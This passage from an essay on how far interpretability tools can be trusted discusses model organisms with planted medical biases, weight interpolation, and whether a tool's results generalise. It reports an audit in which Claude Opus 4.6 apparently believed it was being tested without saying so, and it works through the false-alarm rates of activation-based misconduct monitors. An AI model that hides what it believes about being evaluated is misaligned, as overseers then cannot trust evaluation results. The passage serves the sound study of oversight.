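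The direction of the effects varies. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in 163 models that answer medical questions, then studied them with a tool that reads words out of activations. Among the models with the race bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge tended to reveal more about the bias (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Among those with the gender bias, models that had kept more of their conversational ability tended to reveal less (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. Restoring a model's abilities might not itself change how well a tool works.

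A tool's success rate therefore depends on how researchers made the organisms as well as on the tool. Applying that rate to an ordinary model is difficult because it is unclear which organisms the model most resembles. Doctors have the same difficulty when they choose a reference class for a patient.

Wang and colleagues recommend moving an organism part of the way back towards the model it came from. If a weight was W₀ before the researchers planted the behaviour and W₁ afterwards, they replace it with (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁, where q is between 0 and 1. With W₀ = 0.50, W₁ = 0.60 and q = 0.8, the new weight is 0.58. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak by q = 0.6. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy recovered and its reasoning became more natural again.

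Researchers could use this method to make a series like Magnus's lettered grids, testing a tool at several values of q to see whether it still works as the organism comes to resemble an ordinary model. The series would end early because the behaviour itself fades. Still, if a tool got steadily worse while the behaviour stayed equally strong, researchers would have good reason not to rely on it for natural behaviours.

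### Reasons to expect success to carry over

Magnus's third premise requires a positive reason to think that a tool's success extends to cases people can't check, and using the same tool isn't reason enough. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Researchers had applied a sparse autoencoder to a model's activations from chat conversations and found a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

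Lee and colleagues give an imaginary example of how this can happen. In a translation model's training examples, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that is active for these people and makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might respond to men, in which case it may not be. Tests on similar examples can't distinguish these possibilities, but a sentence about a woman who is a doctor could. Success on familiar cases is therefore a better guide to new ones if the familiar cases vary in the same ways.

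Knowing how a tool works also helps analysts judge when to trust it. Gradient attribution relies on the same mathematics in every network, whether or not anyone planted a behaviour there, and people know some of the ways it can mislead. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input up to a maximum of 1. If the input is 3, a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0, even though lowering the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. An analyst who knows this can also test larger changes.

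Agreement between tools on natural behaviours is another possible reason to trust them on unknown mechanisms. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. The agreement is stronger evidence if the methods don't share faults. For example, two tools that read activations might both detect the idea of a test even when it has no effect on what the model does.

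Interventions can help rule that out. If a model behaves well because it represents its situation as a test, suppressing that representation should change its behaviour in a predictable way. A successful prediction would be much stronger evidence than another reading, although several circuits might still be consistent with it, as in the tests on XOR networks.

Researchers also have an advantage over Galileo's contemporaries, because they can check many natural behaviours directly by editing prompts. If a tool improved predictions on Karvonen and colleagues' questions, that would be evidence that it works on more than planted behaviours. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to cases where no simple edit gives the answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what a model did. Karvonen and colleagues think interpretability tools are most valuable in these cases,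 because nothing else can check the answer.

### Using a monitor without fully trusting it

Some developers already use such tools. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems. The team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, has made a similar change. People can monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but Lindsey explains that monitoring models from the inside has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

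According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Using a monitor this way is a weaker commitment than van Fraassen's acceptance of a theory, which includes believing everything the theory implies about observable things. People can use a monitor without believing that most of its alarms are correct, and they are cautious because it makes mistakes, not because it describes something unobservable.

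Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve serious misconduct by a model. A monitor flags 80 of these and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 1,079 in all. Only about 7 per cent of the alarms are correct, so each one needs checking before anyone believes it. But investigators will find 80 of the 100 cases by reading only the flagged conversations, about one in 93 of the total. They will need some other defence against the 20 cases the monitor missed.
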